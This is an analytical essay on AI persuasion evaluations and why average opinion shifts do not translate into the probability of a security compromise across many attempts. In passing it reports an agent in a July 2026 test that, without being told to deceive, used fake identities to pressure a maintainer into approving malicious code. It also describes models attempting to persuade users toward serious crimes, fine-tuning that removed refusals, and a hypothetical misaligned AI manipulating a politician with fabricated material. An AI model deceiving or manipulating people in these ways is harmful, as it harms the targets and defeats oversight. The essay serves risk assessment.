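# Average persuasion effects and the chance of at least one compromise at deployment scale

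## Why an average does not settle a security question

A persuasion evaluation tests how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system can change what people think or do by communicating with them. In a common design, participants rate their agreement with a statement, discuss it with the AI in a text conversation, and rate it again, while a control group chats about something unrelated. The researchers then report the *average treatment effect*, which is the difference in mean outcome between the people the AI tried to persuade and the control group. People also use these results to judge security risks, such as whether an AI could talk somebody into giving an attacker what he needs. An average treatment effect cannot settle that question on its own, however well the researchers ran the experiment.

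*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI moved agreement with British policy proposals by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, more than conversations with elite competitive debaters did. This figure is of little help to a head of security who wants to know whether an AI will talk any of her company's 1,000 employees into releasing a secret this year. The participants changed a rating on a policy question, whereas an employee who released a secret would be breaking the rules of their job. The figure also averages over all participants, but one employee giving way is enough to put the company in trouble. A serious breach is therefore possible even if the average effect is tiny, and a large average effect doesn't mean that any breach will occur.

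### Attempts, targets and compromises

An *attempt* is one try at influencing one person, the *target*. It can be a single message or a whole conversation, so any success rate needs a unit. If one scam conversation in 1,000 succeeds and each conversation has ten messages, the success rate per message is about one in 10,000, and a reader who confuses the two units is off by a factor of ten.

A *compromise* is a target doing the specific thing the attacker needs, such as handing over a credential or approving a request. A changed opinion alone does not count, but published "success rates" often measure just that. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, lists rates of successful persuasion between 82 and 99 per cent for models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It defines success as a significant shift of opinion, in a person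 or in another AI model. Because the target did not have to take any action, these rates do not measure the chance of a compromise.

A *campaign* is all the attempts one attacker makes towards one goal. The *per-attempt success rate*, p, is the probability that one attempt ends in compromise. The *exposure*, N, is the number of attempts made over the period a claim covers, which is a year in the company's case. Together, p and N determine the *campaign success probability*, the probability of at least one compromise in N attempts.

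Suppose that each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance (p) of causing a compromise and that each employee faces 50 attempts a year. The chance that any one employee is compromised during the year is about 0.5 per cent. The company's 1,000 employees together face 50,000 attempts, so it should expect around five compromises a year. If the attempts are independent and share the same p, the probability of at least one compromise in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 99.3 per cent for the company. The company's risk is higher because it faces more attempts, not because the persuader is more skilful or the employees more gullible.

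The same p would be hard to detect in a test. If 1,000 people each faced one attempt, the testers would record no compromises about nine times out of ten and might well report that the AI had failed.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe this problem for language models, which developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries before deploying them to answer billions a day. They give two reasons a test can miss a failure. Deployment queries may differ in kind from test queries, and even if they don't, there are far more of them, so rare outputs have more chances to occur. The paper counts queries to a model rather than approaches to a person, but both reasons also apply to persuasion studies. Employees under attack differ from paid participants, and there may be many more attempts than any study could include.

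### Harm that grows with the average and harm that needs one success

For some harms, the average effect per person is close to the right measure. In an election, the votes a campaign gains are roughly that average multiplied by the number of people reached, and it hardly matters which individuals changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the campaign that most effectively shifts public opinion can win a close election. The same is true of the total raised by a charity appeal and of shifts in public opinion on vaccination or immigration. In each case, an AI that moves the average twice as far has about twice the total effect.

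An attacker can steal a credential without shifting average opinion. Suppose two AI systems each talk to 1,000 people. System A shifts everyone's opinion by two points and gets nobody to disclose anything. System B persuades one person to type out a password and has no effect on the other 999. Even if that person's opinion moved by the full 100 points, System B's average shift would be 0.1 points, which is a twentieth of System A's and too small for most experiments to distinguish from zero. A political party has more reason to worry about System A, but a bank that ranked the systems by average persuasiveness would wrongly treat System A as the greater threat.

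The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, puts both kinds of harm under the heading of harmful manipulation. This is one of four risks that providers must assess in every case, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes the definition, which refers to "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". An average shift of opinion is useful evidence about large populations, but much weaker evidence about one official with the power to approve something.

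Persuasion attempts differ in how many people must act for them to succeed. Changing the result of a close election may take tens of thousands of votes, while swaying a board may take four directors out of seven and stealing a password may take one employee. When many people must act, individual differences mostly cancel out and the result depends on the average effect. Stealing a password depends instead on the most susceptible employee on their worst day, because one is enough.

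One compromise is often not enough for an attacker to succeed, so whether it is enough has to be checked in each case. A large payment may need two signatures, and a stolen password may be useless without a second device. The company in the example had a 99 per cent chance of suffering at least one compromise. If the attacker needed ten separate compromises, the same assumptions would give him only about a 3 per cent chance of reaching his goal.

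Counting the people involved is not always easy, though. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that tries to make a politician stop trusting a loyal adviser. Over a month, the politician hears doubts from a chief of staff, reads a think-tank report that the AI fabricated and receives a flood of partly synthetic letters from constituents. Only the politician has to act in the end, but the plan depends on influencing several people around him, none of whom does anything that looks like a security breach. This thought experiment assumes an AI far more capable and more trusted than today's, but it shows that compromising one decision-maker can take more than one successful attempt at persuasion.

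Some attacks need an effect that lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A similar decline would help the defender if a recruited insider had to keep copying documents for a year, unless the AI stayed in touch and renewed the effect. It would come too late to stop an employee from typing in a password a minute after the conversation ended.

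### Three sources of persuasion

The source of the persuasion matters because it governs how large N can become and whether anybody is choosing the targets.

The most familiar source is a person using an AI, for instance a fraudster or an intelligence service. AI can raise both the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) and the number of attempts (N). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the expected probability without it. This is much closer to what the head of security needs than a shift of opinion, because it concerns whether an attack works. The ratio has to be read alongside the baseline probability, since doubling a one-in-ten chance adds far more risk than doubling a one-in-a-million chance. Scams and personalised pressure used to need human labour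 for every conversation, which limited N, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect AI to ease that limit. If AI doubled p and let the fraudster make ten times as many attempts, the expected number of compromises would rise twentyfold.

An AI can also be misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its developers intended. Such aims could arise by accident in training, or an outsider could plant them there. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* considers both routes and argues that the main danger would lie in trust. An assistant that has given good advice for months does not resemble a salesman, so its user may never notice that it is trying to persuade them. A milder form has already occurred, in which people set the aim and the AI chose only the method. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* on a cyber test it ran in July 2026 describes an agent that used fake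 identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused. Because the attack depended on a single approval, an average persuasion effect would not have been useful for assessing it.

The remaining source is a chatbot that influences its users without anyone intending it to. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, described how a developer could cause this by training a system on simple customer feedback. Customers would reward answers they like, and the system would learn to tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes how research attention has since shifted from the mass broadcasting of misleading content towards sycophancy (an AI's habit of agreeing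 with and flattering its user) and emotional exploitation. It also puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million.

This last case has no attacker, so there is no campaign and, strictly speaking, no compromise. The exposure is all use of the product. Much of the possible harm grows with the average effect, because a slight push in one direction reaches many people. But a single bad outcome can also matter. For example, an engineer might ask a chatbot whether it is safe to skip a check, get the agreeable answer and skip it. A security claim about deliberate attackers does not cover such cases, and whoever makes the claim should say so.

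These sources overlap. If a fraudster gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the method, the agent may make attempts he never planned, aimed at people he has never heard of.

### From an evaluation result to a security claim

Getting from "opinions moved by 14 points" to "nobody will talk our staff into releasing the secret this year" takes five steps. Each step needs its own evidence, and measuring one precisely does not make up for guessing at another.

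1. Establish what the evaluation measured. This means stating which AI system took part, what kind of conversation it held and with whom, which outcome the researchers recorded, and what they compared it with.

2. Move from opinions to acts. Earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Their own final experiment did measure an act, a donation to charity out of a £1 study bonus, but giving away some pennies is a long way from breaking a rule at work.

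3. Move from acts in a test to a per-attempt success rate in the real setting. Participants in a study have agreed to talk, often for a quarter of an hour, while an employee can ignore the message or report it, which would make the real p lower. An attacker can pick out the most susceptible people and try again with a new story, which would make it higher. Direct tests are hard to arrange, since, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, evaluating manipulation in realistic settings raises ethical concerns.

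4. Combine the rate with the exposure to get a campaign success probability. This requires an estimate of N for a stated period, and some account of how p varies between people and whether one attempt affects the next.

5. Move from the campaign to the harm. The answer depends on how many compromises the attacker needs, how long their effect has to last, and how often the defenders notice and stop him first. Only then can the head of security state a probability for her company and for the year, along with how confident she is in it.

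## What persuasion evaluations measure

Some persuasion evaluations measure how far people's opinions moved, while others count the people who changed sides or gave money. In others, a second AI model plays the target instead of a person. None of the evaluations described below measured how often an AI can talk someone into a damaging or forbidden act.

### Shifts of opinion

The largest experiments concern political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two rounds of messages and still collect a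 fixed fee, but on average they stayed for seven rounds and nine minutes.

The most persuasive unmodified commercial model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the figures reflect what AI could do in early 2025.

Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points, about three points less than a conversation did, so it had around two thirds of the conversation's effect. This matters for exposure because an attacker can send a message to somebody who would never agree to a nine-minute chat. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

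Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), whose 14-point result appeared in the previous section, added human persuaders to this design. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three measured opinions on ten British policy positions, with conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject.

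The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Members of the public moved it by 4.7 points. In a separate experiment, professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it by 5.9 points more than they did.

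AI may have become more persuasive between the 2025 and 2026 results, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show it. The later one used ten positions instead of 707, and the debaters had picked those ten because they expected to argue them well. Every AI in the later experiment was also instructed to rely on facts and evidence, whereas the earlier one spread its conversations across eight strategies, some of which worked less well.

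The AI's lead over the debaters also depended on the length and speed of its replies. They averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An attacker impersonating a colleague would face a similar limit, because answering every question instantly with 300 words would soon look suspicious. The 4.6-point lead might therefore shrink or vanish in that setting.

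### Gifts of money

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured an action, donating to charity. Each of the 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, while the control group talked to an AI about something non-political. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

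Compared with the control group, people gave an average of 21.3p more after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser. Over 1,000 conversations, the AI would raise about £213 extra and canvassers about £66.

The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is much less certain than the 14.7p gap between the AI and the canvassers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p, which would make the AI's 21.3p about 14 times as large, to 11.6p, which would make it less than twice as large. A ratio can vary widely when its denominator is small and uncertain, and the same problem will affect any claim that AI multiplies a rare kind of success.

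The average gift also combines two effects. Compared with the canvassers, the AI persuaded six more people in every 100 to give something, and those who gave donated 12.9p more on average. The first effect is more useful for security, because a person either hands over a password or doesn't. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on donations.

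Researchers report all these results in percentage points, but the unit means something different in each case. In the opinion experiments, a percentage point is one step on a 100-point rating scale. In the donation experiment, it is one penny per person. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 12.8 percentage points, where each point is one extra signature per 100 people. The petition figure counts people who acted, so it has the same form as a per-attempt success rate. The 14-point opinion figure measures movement on a rating scale, so it does not mean that 14 people in 100 did what the AI wanted.

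Success rates also depend on who is counted. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues left out participants who quit before the persuasion began or who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task. This makes sense for measuring how persuasive a conversation is, but an attacker's success rate has to include everyone he approaches. If one target in 20 replies and one in ten of those conversations succeeds, the attacker succeeds with only one in 200 of the people he approaches.

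### Manipulation experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason instead of offering them reasons. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants, running one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India).

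Participants first stated a view, for example on how to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then discussed the choice with an AI that had secret instructions to push them towards one option. In the "explicitly steered" version, the instructions also required specific manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicitly steered" version, they set the same kind of goal without the tactics, and prohibited deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation. Afterwards, participants stated their view again and could take small actions based on it, such as signing a petition or staking part of a bonus.

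The control group turned over information cards that also favoured one option, whereas control groups in the British experiments chatted about something neutral. The comparison therefore shows only whether the AI persuaded people better than one-sided cards did. An AI that only matched the cards could still have persuaded many people.

A reader could easily miss this in the health results. The researchers counted a "flip" when someone switched from the food supplement they had preferred to the one the AI or the cards recommended. Flips occurred in 234 of the 505 people who saw cards (46 per cent) and 197 of the 484 who talked to the non-explicitly steered AI (41 per cent). The AI did no better than the cards, but about four in ten people still ended up preferring the supplement it recommended. Some of them might have switched without hearing any argument, and measuring how many would require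 another control group that received no advice.

#### How often the AI used manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They used another language model to flag the AI's replies in the public policy studies that contained at least one of eight cues. It flagged 30.3 per cent of replies from the explicitly steered AI and 8.8 per cent from the non-explicitly steered one.

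These are rates per reply, and each conversation had at least five rounds. If cues were spread randomly across replies, a rate of 8.8 per cent would put at least one cue in 37 per cent of conversations with five replies. The real share could be well below that, because cues may cluster in a few conversations. The marking was also imperfect. The marking model agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but with human reviewers on only 57 per cent of deliberately difficult ones.

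Using more cues did not reliably make the AI more successful. In public policy, the explicitly steered AI used cues more than three times as often as the other version, but there was no significant difference in how many people changed their views or acted. Steering did increase success in some of the finance and health comparisons. Within conversations, blaming or disparaging other groups was associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less.

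These correlations do not show which tactics work. An AI may appeal to guilt when a participant is already resisting, which would make the appeal look ineffective even if it helped a little. But the results are evidence against using the frequency of manipulative language as a measure of danger. A company that halved the number of manipulative replies could not assume it had halved the number of people persuaded.

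Results also varied by country and subject. The AI had its largest advantage over the cards in finance and its smallest in health. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A rate measured among British volunteers discussing investments may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate among staff at an Indian hospital.

### From an odds ratio to a rate

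Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another.

In finance, 502 people initially favoured the fund that the explicitly steered AI argued against. Of these, 327 switched, moving most of their money to the other fund, and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 1.87. Among the comparable people who saw cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second, before rounding, gives the published odds ratio of 3.44.

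The AI's success rate was 65.1 per cent (327 out of 502), and the cards' was 35.2 per cent (153 out of 435). The difference was 30 percentage points, and people were 1.85 times as likely to switch with the AI, not 3.44 times.

A reader who has only the odds ratio (OR) and the control group's rate (p₀) can recover the other group's rate (p₁) with this formula:

p₁ = (OR × p₀) / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

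With an odds ratio of 3.44, a control rate of 0.352 corresponds to a treatment rate of 0.651. If the control rate were one in 10,000, the same odds ratio would give a treatment rate of about 3.4 in 10,000. For rare events, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of rates. But it doesn't determine how large the rates are, so an odds ratio of 3.44 can mean 30 extra successes in every 100 attempts or fewer than three in every 10,000. There is also no reason to expect the ratio for moving imaginary money to hold for giving away a real password.

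The study's counts give the following rates for the explicitly steered AI. The first row includes only people who started out on the other side, and the other rows include everyone in the group.

| Outcome | Cards | Steered AI | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other fund | 35.2% | 65.1% | 30.0 | 3.44 |
| Staked bonus money on their chosen investments | 52.1% | 62.3% | 10.3 | 1.52 |
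| Agreed to sign a petition | 33.6% | 40.3% | 6.7 | 1.34 |
| Agreed to donate to a civic group | 12.1% | 14.7% | 2.6 | 1.25 |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 11.0% | 1.3 | 1.16 |

The confidence intervals for the donation and the supplement trial include an odds ratio of 1, so the AI may have had no advantage over the cards in either case. The AI had a clearer effect on whether participants staked bonus money, but they believed they might double that money, so staking it was more of a gamble than a sacrifice.

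A participant who moved only from 51 to 49 per cent in the safe fund would count as having switched funds, if the AI had argued for the risky one. The actions were also matched to each participant's final view. A person who had come to oppose a policy saw a petition against it, and a person who had settled on an investment plan could stake money on that plan. Nobody had to act against their own judgement or break a promise, whereas an employee who gives a stranger a password usually does.

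### Tests without human targets

Researchers cannot ethically try to recruit volunteers into terrorism to see how many would join. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, avoid this problem by measuring whether a model will try to persuade. In their Attempt to Persuade Eval, researchers instruct the model being tested to persuade a user of some statement. A second model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing. A third model judges whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt to persuade, and a further check catches outright refusals.

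The test covers 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories that range from harmless facts to serious crimes. Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements. For the most harmful statements, such as that the user should abduct people for ransom, GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases. It refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the user in about 30 per cent of the harmful cases.

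These results describe models from 2025 and can become outdated quickly. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less likely to attempt persuasion on extreme topics than versions tested earlier.

The judging model's verdicts on whether a persuasion attempt took place matched the majority view of three human reviewers 84 per cent of the time. The model was much worse at grading how forceful an attempt was, and did no better than chance on a 100-step scale. The researchers therefore report only whether an attempt took place.

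A willingness rate bears on how many attempts a campaign can include, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed. An attacker can still use a model that refuses seven requests in ten by rephrasing the request, unless the model refuses every version. The attacker may also be able to remove the model's safeguards. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's customisation service using a method designed to do this, and its refusal rate on the harmful topics fell from between 9 and 39 per cent, depending on the topic, to 2 per cent or less. Because the test openly instructs the model to persuade, it reveals little about an AI that pursues a hidden aim of its own, as the researchers acknowledge.

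The main argument for measuring willingness is that an attempt that fails in a test can succeed elsewhere. Kowal and colleagues point out that any test may miss the people most likely to be influenced, and that for the worst crimes even a low success rate would do serious harm. This is a good reason not to be reassured when a persuader fails in a small study. But measuring willingness doesn't show how often attempts succeed, and two equally willing models could have very different success rates.

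Simulated-user games produce a success rate. In OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to donate money or to say a particular word. Each outcome is a specific act by the target, which is closer to a compromise than any opinion score is. But the target is a language model, with no job to lose and no colleague to consult, and Kowal and colleagues cite several critics who dispute that models can stand in for people in such tests. The same doubt applies to the rates of 82 to 99 per cent in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, mentioned in the previous section, in cases where the target was another model.

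Akbulut and colleagues provide some evidence of how misleading simulated users can be. When models replaced real participants in their public policy test, the share of replies with manipulative cues more than doubled, from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent for the explicitly steered AI and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent for the non-explicitly steered one. The researchers think this is probably because the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones. Part of the increase could also come from the AI's prompts, which the researchers could make more aggressive in simulation than with real people. Whatever the cause, the difference appeared in the AI's own behaviour, which should be easier to simulate than a person's decision to give in.

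Older tests often had no conversation. In evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2024, one group of people supplied the prompts and another judged how persuasive the resulting text was. These evaluations are now of historical interest, because in the later experiments conversation persuaded people more than a single message did.

### What the designs leave out

The human experiments all used volunteers, most or all of them paid, who may be easier or harder to persuade than an attacker's real targets. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, an account of the 2025 experiments, says it remains unclear to what extent people would choose to have such long conversations outside a survey.

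Conversations were also short, typically nine to 14 minutes, and the persuader was a stranger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that many people exchange messages with friends or doctors they already trust, and that such relationships can make a message unusually effective. Simulated tests have not filled this gap. Kowal and colleagues settled on three rounds of messages because longer conversations between models tended to drift off topic. So none of these tests cover an attacker who spends three months befriending an engineer.

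Akbulut and colleagues kept the requests harmless because, they explain, causing participants real harm would be indefensible. They used small stakes as an indicator of larger risks. The head of security in the previous section would find plenty of evidence that AI can influence her staff, but no figure she could use as p.

| Design | Unit | Outcome | Control | Sample | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
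| Opinion shift, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | One conversation | Average rating from 0 to 100 | No persuasive conversation | 76,977 people | Any act; people who would not volunteer |
| Opinion shift against human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | One conversation | Average rating from 0 to 100 | Neutral chat with an AI | 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, including the donation experiment | Any act; persuaders whom the target already trusts |
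| Donation, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | One conversation | Share of a £1 bonus given | Neutral chat with an AI | 2,888 people | Costly or forbidden acts; repeated contact |
| Manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues | One conversation for outcomes; one reply for cues | Changes of view, small commitments and manipulative cues | One-sided information cards | 10,101 people | Acts against the participant's own judgement; a group given no advice |
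| Attempt to Persuade Eval, Kowal and colleagues | One message | Whether the model tries to persuade | None; harmless topics for comparison | 600 topics per model | Human targets; any success rate |
| Simulated-user games | One game | Whether another model pays or says a word | Depends on the game | As many games as the testers run | Human targets; real consequences |

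## From an average shift to one person acting

The head of security has averages from large experiments but no measured p. She can't work out p from the averages, because groups of people who react to an AI in very different ways can produce the same average, and because someone can change their opinion without acting on it. The averages still rule out some possibilities.

### Different people, same average

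Suppose an AI raises agreement by an average of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Any of these four groups of people would produce that result:

| What the AI does to people | Average shift | Share who move up 50 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up 10 | 10 | 0% |
| One in ten moves up 100, and the rest stay put | 10 | 10% |
| One in five moves up 50, and the rest stay put | 10 | 20% |
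| One in three moves up 50, and the rest move down 10 | 10 | 33% |

An attacker who needs one person to change dramatically would fail with everyone in the first group but succeed with many people in the other groups.

An experiment cannot directly show which row is true. Statisticians write Y₁ for the rating a person would give after talking to the AI and Y₀ for the rating they would give without it. The AI's effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. But each participant either talks to the AI or doesn't, so researchers see only one of the two ratings.

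The average avoids this problem. The average of everyone's Y₁ − Y₀ equals the average Y₁ minus the average Y₀, and researchers can estimate those two averages from two randomly assigned groups. The share of people who moved 50 points or more can't be estimated this way, because it depends on which Y₁ belongs with which Y₀.

Comparing a participant's ratings before and after the conversation can't reliably show whether that person was persuaded, because people often give a different answer when asked the same question twice. Somebody who misread the statement the first time could jump 40 points without any persuasion. A control group removes such changes from the average, but not from one person's score.

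The difficulty applies to every kind of treatment. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that even a randomised trial cannot show what share of people benefit from a treatment without strong, untestable assumptions, and that people commonly misunderstand this.

### What an average rules out

Suppose the AI lowers nobody's agreement and raises the average by 10 points. Then at most 20 per cent of people can have moved up 50 points or more, since a larger group would by itself have raised the average by more than 10. By the same reasoning, at most 10 per cent can have moved 100. Both limits follow from Markov's inequality. When no effect is negative, the share of people with an effect of at least *a* cannot exceed the average effect divided by *a*.

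The limit is looser if some people move backwards, because their losses offset other people's gains. If nobody moves back by more than *b* points and the average effect is *m*, the limit becomes (*m* + *b*) / (*a* + *b*). Allowing people to move back by up to 10 points raises it from 20 to 33 per cent, and allowing the full 100 raises it to 73 per cent. The average also sets no minimum, since it's possible that nobody moved 50 points.

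Researchers know more than the average, because they have the full spread of ratings in both groups. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, derive the tightest limits that this information allows. Their limits concern the share of people whose effect is at most δ. For every possible rating *y*, take

D(*y*) = P(Y₁ ≤ *y*) − P(Y₀ < *y* − δ).

The share is at least the largest value of D(*y*), or zero if no value is positive. It is at most 1 plus the smallest value of D(*y*), or 1 if no value is negative. The lower bound holds because anyone with Y₁ at most *y* and Y₀ at least *y* − δ has an effect of δ or less, and D(*y*) is the smallest share of people who can meet both conditions.

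In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 2. Half the control group scores 2, while 70 per cent of the treated group scores 0. These shares add up to 120 per cent, so the treatment must move at least 20 per cent of people from the top of the scale to the bottom. It can move at most 50 per cent that far. An influential earlier formula by Fan and Park gives a minimum of zero here because it doesn't properly handle outcomes that can take only certain values, such as most persuasion ratings.

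In practice, the limits can be far apart. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) uses this approach to estimate that at least 28 per cent of pawnshop customers would save money if they had to repay in a structured way. The estimate rises to around 90 per cent if the requirement is also assumed to leave customers' ranking by cost unchanged. Both estimates use the same data, so most of the difference comes from that assumption, and nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the requirement.

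### When the outcome is an act

The same problem arises when the outcome is a yes or a no. Suppose that 15 per cent of people do something after talking to the AI, compared with 10 per cent of a control group. It is tempting to conclude that the AI was decisive for 5 per cent of people, but the AI may also have put some people off. These populations would both produce the same result:

| Type of person | Nobody put off | As many put off as possible |
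|---|---|---|
| Acts with or without the AI | 10% | 0% |
| Acts only after talking to the AI | 5% | 15% |
| Acts only without the AI | 0% | 10% |
| Never acts | 85% | 75% |

The share who act only because of the AI therefore lies between 5 and 15 per cent. In the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, 14.7 per cent of people agreed to donate to a civic group after talking to the steered AI, compared with 12.1 per cent of those who saw cards. Ignoring sampling error, between 2.6 and 14.7 per cent would have agreed after talking to the AI but not after seeing the cards.

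This uncertainty almost disappears for a compromise. Very few employees send a stranger their password unprompted, so the control rate is close to zero. If it is exactly zero, the AI can't dissuade anyone who would otherwise have sent their password, so the minimum and maximum both equal the rate among people who talked to the AI. A test that counted compromises directly would therefore give the head of security her p without these calculations. But it would not show whether the same few people give way every time, which matters once an attacker makes repeated attempts.

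### How much groups differ

The calculations so far show what is possible. To learn what is likely, researchers usually compare the average effect in different groups, such as young and old people.

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that such groups react to persuasive information in much the same way. An argument for immigration, for example, makes both supporters and opponents of immigration slightly more supportive, by about the same amount. Coppock bases this on 23 survey experiments, some new and others replications or reanalyses of earlier work. He argues against the theory that persuasion backfires because people twist unwelcome evidence until it strengthens their existing views.

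Related studies found similar results. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people to see whether small average effects concealed large effects in particular circumstances. They found that the effects were small regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared 27 experiments with their replications, using 101,745 survey responses, and found that effects were mostly similar across subgroups, with some exceptions. They suggest that this partly explains why studies of easily recruited volunteers often find the same average effects as studies of nationally representative samples.

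The 20 per cent limit holds only if nobody moves backwards. That is more plausible if Coppock is right that persuasion rarely backfires, but his claim is about the average of each group, which can rise even while some members move the other way.

Other political scientists have questioned how far the claim extends. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book, John Sides asks whether persuasion is really parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. Jamie Druckman points out that the book doesn't explore messages aimed at particular people, or differences in people's ability and motivation to think about a message. An attacker is likely to target messages and exploit those differences.

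The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues provide similar evidence for AI. The researchers divided participants in 14 ways, by demographics, politics and psychology, which produced 49 subgroups. The AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across the subgroups and was statistically significant in 45 of them. The AI's own effect may have varied more or less than this, because the range covers only its advantage over people.

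Of the 14 characteristics, only participants' knowledge of the issue and their initial opinion clearly changed the AI's advantage. Knowledge made a difference of less than two points. The AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people who started out relatively opposed (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points among those who were relatively favourable (at the 75th). The researchers note that people who already agreed had less room to move.

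The AI also won over a larger share of opponents. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various kinds of human persuader. These changes need not have been large, because an opponent close to the midpoint could become a supporter by moving a few points. The 48 per cent also includes anyone who would have switched after a neutral chat.

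If people differed greatly in which arguments moved them, an AI should be much more persuasive when it knows whom it is talking to. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some AIs the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on personal details such as age and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. These details therefore helped little in choosing political arguments. An attacker who knows that an employee is waiting for a parcel has more useful information.

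### Why a susceptible minority can go unnoticed

As with System B in the first section, one person in 1,000 who moves by the full 100 points adds only 0.1 points to the average. If such people are spread evenly across age groups, they add 0.1 points to each group's average, and the groups will look identical.

Even if these people all belonged to the same fifth of the population, they would make up only one in 200 of that group and add 0.5 points to its average. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with elite debaters, their estimate was uncertain by 1.5 points in either direction, even though the debaters alone held 1,030 conversations. A half-point difference would be too small to detect with that much uncertainty. Their four experiments together would have included about seven such people among 6,923 participants, but a company with 1,000 employees could expect to have one.

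*Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (2026) develops tests that can assess how large effects are among the most affected people, not just on average. Applied to persuasion data, these tests might show that a tenth of participants moved much further than the rest, but they probably couldn't detect an effect limited to seven people in several thousand.

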